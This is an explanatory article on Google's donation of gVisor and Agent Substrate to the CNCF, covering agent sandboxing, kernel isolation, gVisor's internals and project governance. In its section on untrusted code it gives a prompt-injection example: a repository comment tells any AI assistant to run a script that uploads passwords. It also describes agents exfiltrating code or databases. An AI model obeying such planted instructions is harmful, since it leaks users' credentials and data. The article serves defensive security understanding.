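# Google's donation of Agent Substrate and gVisor to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation

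## What Google gave away and the terms needed to follow it

On 5 November 2026 Google announced that it was donating gVisor and Agent Substrate, two pieces of software for running AI agents, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). An agent here is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running code or calling tools, and acts on the results. The CNCF is a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation and looks after 231 open-source projects (CNCF, 2026). gVisor is a sandbox that runs untrusted programs while isolating them from the rest of the machine. Agent Substrate runs large numbers of sandboxed agents on a shared pool of machines and takes idle agents off those machines until somebody needs them again. The donation also included a third Google project, OpenRL.

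gVisor is much the older of the two main projects. Google published its source code in 2018, while Agent Substrate first appeared in May 2026 and had reached version 1.0 by the time Google donated it. gVisor developers Etienne Perot and Jing Chen announced the handover of the project, its name and its trademarks in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF* (2026), a month before Google's general announcement.

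The word "sandbox" has two unrelated meanings here. In security, a sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach on the machine and the network. gVisor (2019) describes its sandbox as a way to run an untrusted container without letting it attack or spy on the host's kernel or on other programs there. The CNCF Sandbox, with a capital S, is the foundation's entry stage for young projects, below Incubating and Graduated. CNCF's *Agent Substrate* (2026) page defines this stage as one for experimental projects "not yet widely tested in production". Agent Substrate and gVisor both joined at that stage, though the definition suits Agent Substrate better than gVisor, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already use.

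### From the kernel to the cluster

A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a bug, for example. The agent clones the repository (copies the project's files and their history) onto a machine in a data centre, reads the code, edits it and writes some tests. It runs the tests, passes the output to the model and edits again. *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026) describes the general form of this loop, in which the agent proposes an action, executes code inside a sandbox and feeds the result back to the model for the next turn. Once the tests pass, the agent submits its change and waits for a human reviewer, who may not be available right away.

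Nearly everything the agent does to that machine goes through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. Ordinary programs cannot operate the disk or the network card themselves, but the kernel can because it runs in a privileged mode. When one of the agent's tests reads a file, the test sends the kernel a request, known as a system call, and the kernel fetches the data from the disk. The gVisor team counted about 350 system calls in a 2019 version of Linux.

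A container is a packaged program with its own view of files and processes. The package includes the libraries the program needs, so the agent's tests behave the same way on whichever machine runs the container. Inside it, the agent sees its cloned repository and its own running programs, but not those of other containers. The Linux kernel uses namespaces to restrict what each container can see and cgroups to cap the memory and processor time it can take. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the host kernel, and normally send their system calls directly to it. For this reason, Lacasse (2018) used the heading "Traditional Linux containers are not sandboxes" in *Open-sourcing gVisor, a sandboxed container runtime*, published when Google released gVisor.

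A virtual machine separates programs more thoroughly. It is a simulated computer, with its own kernel and virtual devices, running on a real one. A program called the hypervisor keeps it apart from the host, using processor features known as hardware virtualization. If the coding agent ran in a virtual machine, its tests would make their system calls to the inner kernel, and an attacker who took over that kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor. Even the gVisor developers, who promote an alternative, call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation". They object to the overhead, since each virtual machine has to boot a full second kernel and the host has to set resources aside for it in advance.

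A microVM is a small virtual machine that keeps the separate kernel and hardware virtualization but drops much of the rest to reduce overhead. The open-source project Kata Containers, for instance, runs containers inside microVMs. gVisor gives each sandbox a substitute kernel that runs on the host as a normal program, so it is neither an ordinary container nor a virtual machine.

Most companies that run many containers use Kubernetes to spread them over many machines. Google introduced this open-source system twelve years ago and later donated it, which got the CNCF started. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* documentation describes a cluster as a control plane and a set of machines called nodes. The control plane records what should run and decides where it runs. The smallest unit it handles is the pod, which Kubernetes' *Pods* page defines as a group of one or more containers that share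 storage and network resources and are always placed together.

To start the coding agent, a person or, more likely, another program sends the control plane a request for a pod containing the agent's container. The control plane stores the request and picks a node with room, and the node starts the pod. Although the agent has its own pod, it shares the node's kernel with any other pods running there, including other people's, unless the operator has arranged otherwise.

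### Why the agent's code counts as untrusted

In ordinary software development, somebody has usually read the code before it runs on a company's servers. A coding agent writes a test and runs it seconds later, and the reviewer sees the test only afterwards, if the agent has kept it in the change. Cloudfleet's *Kata Containers* documentation, written for customers of a Kubernetes hosting company, calls code that a language model writes and nobody reviews "untrusted by definition". Even without malice, a test that cleans up after itself with the wrong path can delete unrelated files. Running the tests also executes the cloned project's own code and any libraries that code loads, which the agent's operator may never have read either.

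The text an agent reads is another risk. A repository contains comments, bug reports and instructions for contributors, and strangers can write many of these. The model receives them in the same stream of text as the developer's request and can't reliably tell material to work on from instructions to follow. Suppose a comment in the cloned project asks any AI assistant to run a "setup script" before the tests, and the script uploads whatever passwords it finds. If the model complies, the script runs with the agent's permissions. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Developers train models to resist it, but nobody can guarantee that a model always will.

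The operator has to keep the machine safe whether a harmful command comes from a mistake or an attacker. Google's *Sandboxing Untrusted AI Agents at Scale* (2026), one of the posts that announced the donation, therefore treats an agent's code, commands and tool calls as untrusted and requires isolating them from the host and its network resources. When Google Cloud presented an earlier product for the same purpose, it was concerned about data loss, exfiltration (copying data to an outside location) and damage to production systems.

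A shared kernel makes this worse because the damage can spread beyond the agent that caused it. gVisor's *Security Model* page explains how, using the example of Dirty Cow, a Linux flaw that became public in 2016. The attacking program opened a particular file or made a particular debugging system call, then ran several threads to make two operations collide while the kernel was handling a fresh page of memory. If the timing was right, the program gained control of a page that belonged to the system, and from there an attacker could often take over the whole machine. The attack worked through system calls, the same interface that every program uses for its ordinary work.

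If the coding agent ran such a program in an ordinary container, the container's private view of the machine would be no protection, because the program attacks the kernel that maintains that view. Whoever controls the kernel can read the files and memory of every container on the node. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documentation, which covers sandboxing on its hosted Kubernetes service, uses the word "escape" for a process that breaks out of its container this way. Cloudfleet points out that the process can then also reach the credentials of the node's other workloads, which may give it access to other systems well beyond that machine.

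A program in this position can compromise the host through a system call if the kernel has an unpatched flaw. The gVisor developers write that it is "only one system call away from host compromise", which is a little strong, because a well-maintained machine may have no unpatched flaw that anybody knows of. But most kernels are written in C, which makes memory errors easy to introduce, and the developers say that exploits through system calls are the most common kind. An operator who runs many strangers' agents on one kernel takes the risk that one of them will find a new flaw before it is patched.

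Linux offers a partial remedy. An operator can give the kernel a list of a program's permitted system calls, and the kernel will refuse the rest. Lacasse objected that it is often hard to know beforehand which calls an application will need, and that the list helps little when the flaw is in a call the application needs. The first problem is worse for a coding agent than for the web servers and databases of 2018, because the tests the agent will run do not exist yet when the operator writes the list.

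### Isolation and idle agents

Giving each agent its own physical machine would avoid the shared kernel, but almost no one could afford it, and the machine would sit idle whenever the agent was waiting. The coding agent computes in short bursts, waits for the model to answer between them, and waits for the reviewer at the end. *Agent sandboxing* (Anthony, 2026) quotes Brandon Royal, a Google product manager, who asked, "Should you be holding compute while you're getting coffee?" Royal added that the person might be back in five minutes or in five days, and that Google has no way of knowing which.

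Stopping the agent would lose its work. According to Google, a waiting agent's memory and disk hold things such as the cloned repository, uncommitted edits and programs it has left running. An operator using plain Kubernetes can keep the pod up so that the agent responds promptly when the reviewer's comments arrive, but someone must pay for the machine in the meantime. If the operator shuts the pod down instead, the agent must clone the repository again, reinstall its packages and rebuild what it had in memory while the reviewer waits. Google explains that pods were meant for programs that start, serve traffic and keep running until someone stops them.

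Starting and stopping pods also adds work for the control plane, which has to record and place each one. A few hundred agents would add little, but Google had far more in mind when it first presented Agent Substrate. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) described tens to hundreds of millions of increasingly idle agents, whose rapid suspending and resuming was "pushing the limits of the Kubernetes control plane".

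gVisor isolates an agent's code from the host kernel, so a test containing an exploit like Dirty Cow reaches gVisor's substitute kernel first. Agent Substrate frees the resources held by idle agents. It saves a waiting agent's state, gives its place on the machine to another agent, and restores the first one later, possibly on a different node. CNCF's blog post *why sandboxing your agent is not enough* (2026) describes Agent Substrate as a layer above the sandbox that manages scale, resource use and the life cycle of agents, while gVisor or Kata Containers provides the isolation underneath. gVisor also works without Agent Substrate and did so for years.

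Solving either problem can make the other worse, which is a reason to consider the projects together. Giving every agent its own virtual machine would address the worry about the shared kernel, but each virtual machine ties up memory even while its agent is idle. Packing agents closely onto a few nodes saves money but exposes more neighbouring agents if one escapes. gVisor's page *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* advertises the software as a way to avoid this trade-off, with stronger isolation than a container and less idle memory than a microVM. This is the project's own marketing claim and needs checking against measurements.

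Agent Substrate also contributes to security by controlling what network traffic an agent may send and keeping credentials away from the agent, which a separate kernel cannot do. If the coding agent holds a password for the repository and has an open connection to the internet, a hostile comment can cause it to send the source code to a stranger, even if no kernel has a flaw. The gVisor developers make the same point in their list of what the software does not protect against, where they say that an attacker who takes over a program inside the sandbox keeps access to "whatever the sandbox is configured to have access to".

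## How the projects passed to the foundation and who controls them now

Google applied on 7 September 2026 to give gVisor to the CNCF, two months before its general announcement. The CNCF takes applications for its Sandbox stage through a public page on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The foundation's Technical Oversight Committee, which sets its technical direction, decides which to accept. The table below combines the gVisor developers' dates with those that Google and the CNCF have published for the other projects.

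| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Google first presents Agent Substrate | Royal and Hockin |
| 7 September | Google applies to donate gVisor | Perot and Chen |
| 22 September | The CNCF reviews the gVisor application | Perot and Chen |
| 28 September | The CNCF accepts gVisor | Perot and Chen |
| 2 October | gVisor's developers announce the donation | Perot and Chen |
| October | The CNCF accepts Agent Substrate and OpenRL | Bradstock |
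| 5 November | Google announces all three donations | Bradstock |
| 9–12 November | KubeCon North America, the CNCF's conference, in Salt Lake City | CNCF |
| 10 November | The CNCF names Agent Substrate among its new Sandbox projects | CNCF |
| 2 December | The CNCF publishes its project page for Agent Substrate | CNCF |

The CNCF accepted gVisor on 28 September, but in Google's announcement of 5 November, Bradstock wrote that the three projects had been accepted "last month", in October. Bradstock may have meant entry into the Sandbox, a later step that the gVisor developers still expected "over the next few weeks" on 2 October. For gVisor's acceptance, 28 September is the better date because it is exact and comes from the people running the project.

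There is less evidence for the other two projects. Agent Substrate's application was public by 2 October, when Perot and Chen linked to it. It is number 523 on the CNCF's page and gVisor's is number 521, so Google probably filed them close together. October is the best available date for OpenRL.

The other post that Google published on 5 November contains a smaller error. It places the donation "this week at KubeCon", but 5 November was a Thursday and the conference opened the following Monday.

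gVisor needed only three weeks to get from application to acceptance. OpenTofu, a community version of the infrastructure tool Terraform, applied in January 2024 and waited a year for its review. Palark attributes the delay mainly to a legal threat from HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, and partly to OpenTofu's licence. The CNCF normally accepts only projects under the Apache licence, so OpenTofu needed an exception from the governing board. gVisor already had the right licence, and its owner was the one giving it away.

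### What the CNCF's stages mean

The CNCF has two more stages for active projects above the experimental Sandbox stage. Incubating projects have a small number of users running them successfully in production and "a healthy pool of contributors". Graduated projects are stable and widely adopted, and the foundation considers them ready for production. Inactive projects go into an archive.

The committee checks much more at the later stages. Before a project can move to Incubating, the committee looks for at least three independent organisations that use it in production. For graduation it also wants maintainers (the people who review and approve changes) from at least two organisations, and a security review by an outside firm. This can take a long time. KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines on Kubernetes, graduated on 10 November 2026, ten years after it began, according to CNCF's *Cloud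 Native Computing Foundation Announces KubeVirt Graduation* (2026).

Entry to the Sandbox is fairly open. CNCF's *Sandbox Projects* page invites extensions to existing CNCF projects, independent projects with a new approach, work commissioned by the foundation, and any project that "realistically intends to join CNCF Incubation in future". gVisor fits that last description, which explains why it entered at the stage for experiments after eight years of use. CNCF (2026) announced in March that Google had also donated Agones at the Sandbox level. Agones is a system for running multiplayer game servers that Google started with the games company Ubisoft in 2017.

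Sandbox status is therefore weak evidence of a project's quality, good or bad. By admitting gVisor and Agent Substrate, the CNCF has not certified that they isolate agents securely, that they are fast, or that anyone will fix them promptly when they break. Kubo's *Should You Trust the CNCF 'Graduated' Badge?* (2026), a Kubernetes vendor's guide based on the committee's public meeting notes, warns that even the top-stage badge "is not a safety certificate".

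Google has made Agent Substrate 1.0 generally available on its hosted Kubernetes service, while the CNCF classes the same software as experimental. The version number reflects the developers' view that the software's interfaces are stable. The CNCF's classification depends more on who uses and maintains a project, and Agent Substrate, which first appeared in May, has had little time to attract users and maintainers.

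### What changes hands

All the donated code was already free before the donation. gVisor was under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software on a few conditions, such as keeping the copyright notices. Companies that already ran gVisor can carry on as before.

Google is handing over the name and the trademarks, which matter most in a dispute. Under the licence, dissatisfied users could always have forked the code (copied it and developed it separately). But they could not have called the result gVisor, and most users would probably have stayed with the version that had the name. Once the CNCF owns the trademark, Google can no longer take the name with it if it leaves the project or disagrees with the other maintainers.

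Perot and Chen sorted the remaining changes, which concern daily work on the project, into two batches. Over "the next few weeks" from 2 October, they expected to move gVisor's build and test systems to GitHub Actions and Buildkite, commercial services that people outside Google can also use. Until then, Google's internal tests could block a proposed change. The project would also adopt a new governance model run by maintainers and let people outside Google merge changes into the official code.

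The second batch would take "the next few months". It includes applying for Incubating status, moving the code out of Google's GitHub account, and setting up a long-term voting system that would end Google's sole control.

By early December, only gVisor's entry into the Sandbox had clear public confirmation. Google's 5 November announcement of the donation still linked to gVisor's code under Google's GitHub account. The next post on the gVisor blog, a week later, was about saving and restoring sandboxes faster and didn't mention outside maintainers or the vote. Some of this work may well have happened without an announcement, since projects rarely blog about moving a test system.

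InfoQ's *Google Donates Agent Substrate and gVisor to the CNCF* (2026) describes the donation as placing the projects under "vendor-neutral open-source governance". That is the plan for gVisor, but its developers say the voting system is what will prevent Google from controlling the project unilaterally, and they did not expect to have that system for months.

### Why Google gave gVisor away

gVisor's developers explain the donation mainly by their difficulty in winning users. Perot and Chen divide the existing adopters into large technology companies that can afford to adapt gVisor to their needs (Google, Ant Group, OpenAI and Anthropic) and startups whose business happens to suit it (Modal and Tines). Hobbyists are missing. So is what they call the "middle" of the industry, companies that would gladly use a secure sandbox if their cloud provider sold a cheap one but have no staff to set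 it up.

Tines, which makes software for building agents and automations, has put more work into using gVisor than most companies outside that business would. According to gVisor's list of users, Tines runs each piece of untrusted code in a fresh sandbox restored from a saved state, then discards the sandbox. It has also connected its own versioned storage to gVisor's file system, and it uses gVisor's network software to control each step's access and bandwidth.

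Security auditors and regulators often treat virtualization as a synonym for security, which is an obstacle for gVisor because it does not depend on hardware virtualization. It fails that test regardless of its security record, which its developers claim matches that of virtual machines.

The donation doesn't change gVisor's design, so an auditor who insists on hardware virtualization will still turn it down. It might help indirectly. If gVisor graduates, auditors will have an independent security review to read, and if more platforms offer gVisor, checklists may eventually allow it. Either would probably take years.

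Another obstacle is that gVisor slows down some programs that read and write a lot of data. Google, Ant Group and Modal reduce the slowdown by running modified Linux kernels, but other users run the standard kernel and often get a poor first impression. The developers tried to get their changes into standard Linux, where everyone would benefit. Perot and Chen write that the kernel's maintainers refused "due to gVisor being a wholly-owned Google project".

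That explanation comes from the gVisor developers, who did not make the decision. If they are right, the donation should remove the obstacle, at least once Google has given up control. Kernel maintainers also tend to ask whether a change is useful to more than one program and who will maintain it in ten years. Long-term commitments from several companies would help with maintenance, but would not make a change useful to anyone who doesn't run gVisor. Even if the maintainers accept the patches, most users will have to wait until their cloud provider or Linux distribution adopts a newer kernel.

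The donation is most likely to change the minds of Google's competitors. Nearly all large technology companies use gVisor internally, according to Perot and Chen, yet only Google, DigitalOcean and Modal sell general-purpose computing that runs on it. Perot and Chen see unmet demand in the bug reports, many of which come from people who installed gVisor themselves on other companies' clouds. They conclude that "governance risk" is the likely reason so few companies sell it. A cloud provider that built a product on gVisor would have depended on a competitor for every change it needed.

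This worry is about ownership, so changing the owner can address it. But the developers reached their diagnosis by ruling out other explanations, and some remain. Amazon, for example, has its own microVM software, Firecracker, and might have little use for gVisor no matter who owned it. If a large rival cloud started selling gVisor sandboxes in the next year or two, that would be good evidence that Google's control had been the problem.

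Perot and Chen also hope for uses of gVisor that would earn Google little or nothing. It could run Linux programs on a Mac, much as Wine runs Windows software there. It could also isolate ordinary applications on a Linux desktop, and its developers have already made a replacement for bubblewrap, a tool now used for this. Perot and Chen write that such projects are hard to prioritise under corporate ownership alone. That may be true, but the CNCF mostly offers its projects services such as marketing and legal help, so someone outside Google would still have to choose to build the Mac version.

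### Who will maintain gVisor

When Perot and Chen announced the donation, the Chinese payments company Ant Group, the cloud provider Modal, and Tines had committed to joining gVisor's maintainers "for the long haul." OpenAI, Tencent, and NVIDIA will continue contributing, though Perot and Chen do not list them among the future maintainers. Tencent's engineers wrote on the gVisor blog in April that they run millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents.

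Ant Group is a less obvious partner because it is also heavily involved in Kata Containers, the microVM project that competes with gVisor. Several of Kata's key maintainers work there, according to the OpenInfra Foundation's *Meet Ant Group*. Ant Group therefore knows both approaches well and doesn't need to follow Google's lead, and it could move its engineers to Kata if gVisor disappoints.

The voting system is meant to stop Google from winning every decision by having the most maintainers. For example, if gVisor had twelve maintainers from Google and two each from Ant Group, Modal and Tines, and each person had a vote, Google could win any dispute by twelve to six. Under organisation-based voting, the people from one company vote as a unit. In the simplest version, each company would have one vote, and Google would lose by three to one if the other three opposed it. The effect in practice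 depends on rules that Perot and Chen do not spell out, such as who counts as an organisation and which decisions go to a vote.

Google could keep a good deal of control even under such a system. Maintainers of open-source projects rarely vote. Most decisions depend on who writes a change and who has time to review it, and for gVisor those people have mostly worked at Google. The other companies can outvote Google on a rule or an appointment, but they can't make its engineers work on a feature that Google doesn't want. To change the project's direction, they would have to assign their own engineers, and Modal and Tines are much smaller than Google.

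Some users have the opposite worry, that Google will donate gVisor and then lose interest. Perot and Chen reply that it "would make very little sense" to abandon sandboxing when the need for it has never been clearer. They add that gVisor's contributors at Google pushed for the donation because they expected the project to grow faster. Their argument about Google's interests is plausible, but a blog post by two employees does not bind the company. Google's dependence on gVisor is better evidence that it will keep contributing, because if it stopped, it would have to replace the software or maintain it privately.

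The donation would also make it easier for the project to survive if Google withdrew. Before, outsiders would have had to fork it, find a new name and persuade users to follow. If the planned changes go through, Ant Group, Modal and Tines will already be able to merge code, and the CNCF will own the name. They would still have the difficult task of replacing the work of Google's engineers.

### Two companies behind Agent Substrate

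Solo.io, which sells networking and agent software for Kubernetes, has helped develop Agent Substrate for most of the project's short life. The company had built a similar system and was about to publish it when it heard about Google's project, according to *Agent Substrate powers Kubernetes agents with kagent* on its website. It found that Google's design was very close to its own. Posta (2026), in *Announcing kagent 1.0 GA*, writes that Solo.io has since spent most of the year designing and building Agent Substrate with Google.

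Both companies have commercial reasons to continue. Solo.io sells enterprise releases of Agent Substrate and of kagent, a layer on top of it that tracks users, conversations and agents. Posta reports that customers already run the two together in production. Google offers Agent Substrate to its cloud customers, and Anthony reported from KubeCon that Google is also building on it.

Agent Substrate has maintainers at two companies, Google and Solo.io, so it depends less on Google than gVisor did before the donation. But two is still a small number. If each company had one vote, a disagreement would end in a tie. Users who need something that neither company can sell would have to build it themselves and persuade one of them to accept it.

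Solo.io also has a link to the foundation through Lin Sun, its head of open source. According to Solo.io's workshop page, Sun sits on the CNCF's Technical Oversight Committee, which decides on Sandbox applications. Sun also wrote the July CNCF blog post that introduced many readers to Agent Substrate, after hearing about the project in a conference hallway. Such overlaps are common because the committee draws its members from the companies that build cloud software, but they are a reason not to treat Sandbox entry as a wholly disinterested judgment.

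### Kubernetes and Istio as precedents

Perot and Chen hope that gVisor will follow the path of Kubernetes, which Google gave to the newly formed CNCF in 2015. Kubernetes contributors elect a steering committee, and no employer may hold more than a third of its seats. Amazon and Microsoft, Google's largest competitors in cloud computing, both sell hosted Kubernetes, which is the kind of adoption that gVisor's developers want. gVisor starts from a somewhat weaker position, having won over few rival clouds in eight years, whereas Kubernetes was about a year old when Google donated it and was already attracting other large companies.

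The transfer of Istio, a system that manages network traffic between programs, was more contentious. Google and IBM launched Istio in 2017 with the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2020 Google transferred its trademarks to the Open Usage Commons, a new organisation that Google had helped set up. IBM objected publicly because it had expected the project to go to the CNCF. Google agreed to that only in 2022, and *CNCF Project Moving Levels Status Report* lists Istio among the projects that have since graduated.

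Google no longer dominates Istio as it once did. Solo.io says in *Our Commitment to the Open Source Community* that it is the project's largest corporate contributor and has five people on Istio's steering committee. This is advertising, but it suggests that another firm can gain real influence over a project Google started by hiring enough people to work on it. Istio's rules also helped. In 2020, two years before it joined the CNCF, Istio capped the number of seats any one company could hold, so a project can limit its founder's power without a foundation.

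Kubernetes and Istio are also two of the CNCF's best-known successes. But a project can receive the same legal protection and still attract few outside engineers and be archived. The number of gVisor changes that people outside Google write and approve over the next year will be a better guide to its future than either precedent.

### OpenRL

OpenRL is for training models rather than running finished agents. It coordinates reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Le Fil IA's *Google fait don d'Agent Substrate et de gVisor à la CNCF* (2026), an article written by a French news site's AI agents, describes OpenRL as coordinating large training workloads.

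Training an agent this way creates a sudden demand for sandboxes. If the tasks involve programming, the trainer needs to run untrusted code from thousands of attempts at once. Google says that creating and destroying a pod for each attempt would overload the control plane's database and use up the cluster's network addresses. Agent Substrate can run the attempts in existing pods, and gVisor can isolate their code. Neither requires OpenRL, and Tencent was already training agents in gVisor sandboxes months before the donation.

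## How gVisor isolates a program

gVisor gives each sandbox a substitute kernel, which handles the system calls of the programs inside it. The gVisor README describes this as "Linux by way of Linux". The substitute kernel imitates Linux for the sandboxed program and relies on the real Linux underneath for processor time, memory and disk access.

Inside a gVisor sandbox, the command dmesg, which prints a kernel's log, shows output from the second kernel. The log starts with "Starting gVisor..." and includes lines such as "Committing treasure map to memory...". The second kernel generates these fictional messages when the log is requested, and the sandboxed program cannot read the host's real log. The gVisor developers suggest running dmesg as a quick check that a program is in the sandbox.

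### The parts of a sandbox

Docker and Kubernetes use a program called a runtime, usually runc, for the last step of starting a container. gVisor provides a replacement, runsc, that follows the same industry standard, so an operator can install it and run a coding agent's container without rebuilding it.

The kernel inside the sandbox is called the Sentry. It has its own versions of Linux's process management, memory management, file systems and signals, all written in the programming language Go. Go checks the bounds of arrays and manages memory automatically, which rules out most of the memory errors that C allows, such as writing past the end of a buffer. It doesn't prevent logic errors, such as a missing permission check. The gVisor developers allow no C code in the Sentry, and they confine code that bypasses Go's checks to files whose names end in "unsafe.go", where reviewers can find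 it. They also fuzz the Sentry continuously, feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs.

A separate process, the Gofer, manages the container's files from outside the sandbox. *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (Ranjan, 2023) traces the Gofer to Google's internal use of gVisor, where sandboxed programs needed files from remote storage. The developers assumed that an attacker might take over the Sentry, because it runs so close to untrusted code. They therefore kept the storage passwords in the Gofer, which acted as a trusted intermediary.

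The Sentry includes a network stack called Netstack. According to gVisor's *Networking* page, Netstack tracks connections and assembles packets, then writes them to a virtual network device that Docker or Kubernetes has set up for the container. The host forwards the packets but does not manage the agent's connections.

The last component is a filter that uses seccomp, a Linux feature, to restrict the Sentry's own system calls to a permitted list. Such a list is practical here because it only has to cover the calls the Sentry makes, which the developers know, and not those made by the agent's unpredictable tests.

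*Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024) explains how gVisor builds the filter each time a sandbox starts. gVisor first collects the settings that affect which calls the Sentry will need, such as whether the sandbox has access to a graphics processor. It uses these to generate rules, which can restrict a call's arguments as well as the call itself, and compiles the rules into a program of at most 4,096 instructions. The host kernel then applies the filter to every call the Sentry makes.

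In 2019 the gVisor developers counted 53 host system calls that the Sentry needed without networking, and another 15 with it. If the Sentry attempted any other call, the host kernel would kill the sandbox. The list has changed since then, and the most important change was to the calls for opening files.

### How a call reaches the Sentry

Suppose one of the agent's tests asks for its own process number, using the system call getpid. gVisor has to catch the call before the host kernel carries it out. The component that does this is called a platform, and the default one, Systrap, works as follows on the first such call:

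1. The test executes the processor's system call instruction, just as it would on any Linux machine.
2. The host kernel checks the call against a very restrictive filter that gVisor has placed on the test's thread. Instead of performing the call, the kernel sends the thread a signal.
3. The signal interrupts the test and starts a small function that gVisor installed earlier. This function copies the details of the call into memory shared with the Sentry.
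4. The Sentry looks up the test in its own table of processes and returns the number it finds there.
5. The test continues as if Linux had answered.

The Sentry's table covers only the processes in this sandbox. These are not real host processes and would not appear in a list of the host's processes. In step 2, the host kernel only rejects the call, without running its own code for getpid.

Sending a signal for every call is slow, so Systrap has a shortcut. In *Releasing Systrap*, Bogomolov (2023) explains that programs on x86 processors usually make a system call with a five-byte instruction followed by a two-byte one. When gVisor's function detects this pattern, the Sentry can overwrite the seven bytes with a jump to code that contacts the Sentry directly. The next time the test reaches that point, it skips the signal. A hostile program could undo the change, but it would gain nothing because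 the filter would catch its calls again. Systrap did not have this shortcut on ARM processors when Bogomolov described it.

The other current platform uses KVM, Linux's built-in support for virtual machines. With KVM, the processor's virtualization features pass the program's calls to the Sentry, much as they would to the kernel inside a virtual machine. But the sandbox has no simulated disk or network card and doesn't have to boot a second copy of Linux.

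gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM for physical machines and Systrap for machines that are themselves virtual. Most cloud customers rent virtual machines, where a second layer of virtualization is slow if the provider offers it at all. gVisor's developers no longer support an older platform, ptrace, which worked almost anywhere but was much slower.

Hardware virtualization is optional because the Sentry needs little from a platform. gVisor's *Platform Portability* (2020) lists the requirements: the platform must create separate areas of memory, run programs in them, and return control to gVisor at certain moments, such as when a program makes a system call or touches memory that the kernel has not yet supplied (a page fault). KVM and Systrap both meet these requirements, and the Sentry handles system calls with either one.

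The choice of platform still affects security somewhat, because each platform depends on a different part of the host kernel. A flaw in KVM could endanger sandboxes that use it without affecting Systrap sandboxes, while a flaw in how Linux delivers signals might do the reverse. The gVisor developers warn against assuming that virtualization hardware by itself makes a system more secure. This is a reasonable answer to auditors who insist on such hardware, though the developers have an interest in the matter.

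### Opening a file

Opening a file only sometimes involves the host. If the agent's test opens a file in /proc, where Linux programs look up information about running processes, the Sentry produces the contents itself. The /tmp directory is often in the sandbox's own memory. But a source file that came with the container is on the host's disk, so the Sentry needs the host kernel to reach it.

gVisor prepares for this before the agent starts. The Gofer builds a directory tree that holds only the container's files and confines itself to that tree. The Sentry confines itself to an empty directory, so it has no path to anything on the host. The Gofer then gives the Sentry a file descriptor, which is a handle to an open file or directory, for each set of files the container may use.

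When the test opens the source file, the platform passes the call to the Sentry, which determines what the path refers to and checks whether the test has permission. The Sentry then makes a new call to the host kernel to open the file relative to one of the handles from the Gofer. The host kernel returns a descriptor to the Sentry, which gives the test a separate number for use inside the sandbox. When the test later reads the file, that call also goes to the Sentry, which reads from the host if necessary.

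The main danger here is a path that leads out of the container. A hostile test might create a symbolic link, a file that points to another path, and aim it at the host's password file. The Sentry's filter therefore lets it open files only with an option that stops the host kernel from following such links. According to Ranjan, the Sentry can't leave the container through parent directories either.

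By default, gVisor also protects the container's original files from changes. It places a writable layer, called an overlay, over them and records the agent's edits there, as gVisor's *Filesystem* page explains. Directories the operator mounts from elsewhere on the host do not get an overlay unless the operator asks for one. Without one, any files the agent deletes from those directories are also deleted from the host.

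The Sentry began opening files itself in June 2023, when a feature called directfs became the default in gVisor. Before that, the Gofer opened every file, and the filter blocked the Sentry from opening any. In 2019 the gVisor developers said that the Sentry "can't even open a file!", but that is now true only if the operator turns directfs off.

The change made gVisor faster because the Sentry no longer had to go through the Gofer for each operation, but the developers had to loosen the filter and give the Sentry privileges that override ordinary file permissions. Ranjan acknowledges that gVisor now depends less on the filter and more on Linux's own file isolation, but maintains that this does not compromise security. According to the project's documentation, however, switching directfs off "increases security" but reduces performance. The older arrangement may be worth the slower performance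 for an operator who runs strangers' code on machines with valuable data.

### What an attacker has to get through

gVisor's security rests on a simple rule: the sandboxed program never passes a system call straight to the host kernel. When the Sentry needs something from the host, it composes a new call and doesn't forward the program's arguments. A malicious argument designed to trigger a bug in Linux therefore arrives at different code, by different programmers in a different language, which probably does not have the same bug.

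To take over the host through system calls, an attacker would normally need two flaws. The first would be in the Sentry and give the attacker control of that process. gVisor (2020) notes that the attacker would still be in "a highly restrictive sandbox", without administrator rights and limited to the calls that the filter permits. The second flaw would have to be in the host kernel and reachable through those calls, or in another part of the boundary, such as the Gofer.

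Attacks on the two kernels would more likely happen in sequence, although the gVisor developers say that an attacker must exploit both "simultaneously". Somebody who already had a way into the Sentry could wait for a suitable Linux flaw to become public, so operators still have to patch the host kernel promptly.

The rule still leaves the program some influence on the host. If the agent's test reads a file on the host's disk, the Sentry may make a read call on the host. The test cannot choose the call's exact arguments, but it can choose when and how often to read. If a flaw in the host depended only on a pattern of ordinary reads, the test might trigger it without exploiting a flaw in the Sentry. Host flaws of this kind would be much rarer than those an attacker can trigger with a crafted argument.

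Graphics processors are a larger exception. When a sandboxed program uses one, gVisor passes its requests to the driver in the host kernel, according to the gVisor home page. Perot lists this among the features that need a looser filter. Drivers are large and complicated, so giving a sandbox access to a graphics processor exposes more of the host. A coding agent usually doesn't need that access if its model runs elsewhere.

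### What gVisor does not protect against

gVisor was designed for programs that attack the kernel through system calls, and it does much less against other kinds of attack. One kind exploits the processor itself. In a side-channel attack such as Spectre, a program measures tiny differences in timing to infer data that belongs to other programs on the same processor. It needs only ordinary instructions to do so, and the Sentry doesn't supervise those.

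The gVisor developers leave this defence to the host kernel and the processor's firmware, which operators must keep up to date. Virtual machines have the same weakness. The developers also mention POPSS, a flaw that an attacker could exploit by running code on the processor, without making any particular system call. It also affected the Xen hypervisor.

A program in gVisor can also get around the sandbox through the network, because by default it can open connections much as it could in a normal container. A hijacked agent could, for instance, connect to a database elsewhere in the cluster and copy it if it has no password. gVisor's developers warn that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture" and tell operators to set network rules for each container.

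gVisor also relies on the host's cgroups to stop a program from using up the machine's memory or processor time. An operator who forgets to set those limits may find that one runaway test slows down every agent on the node.

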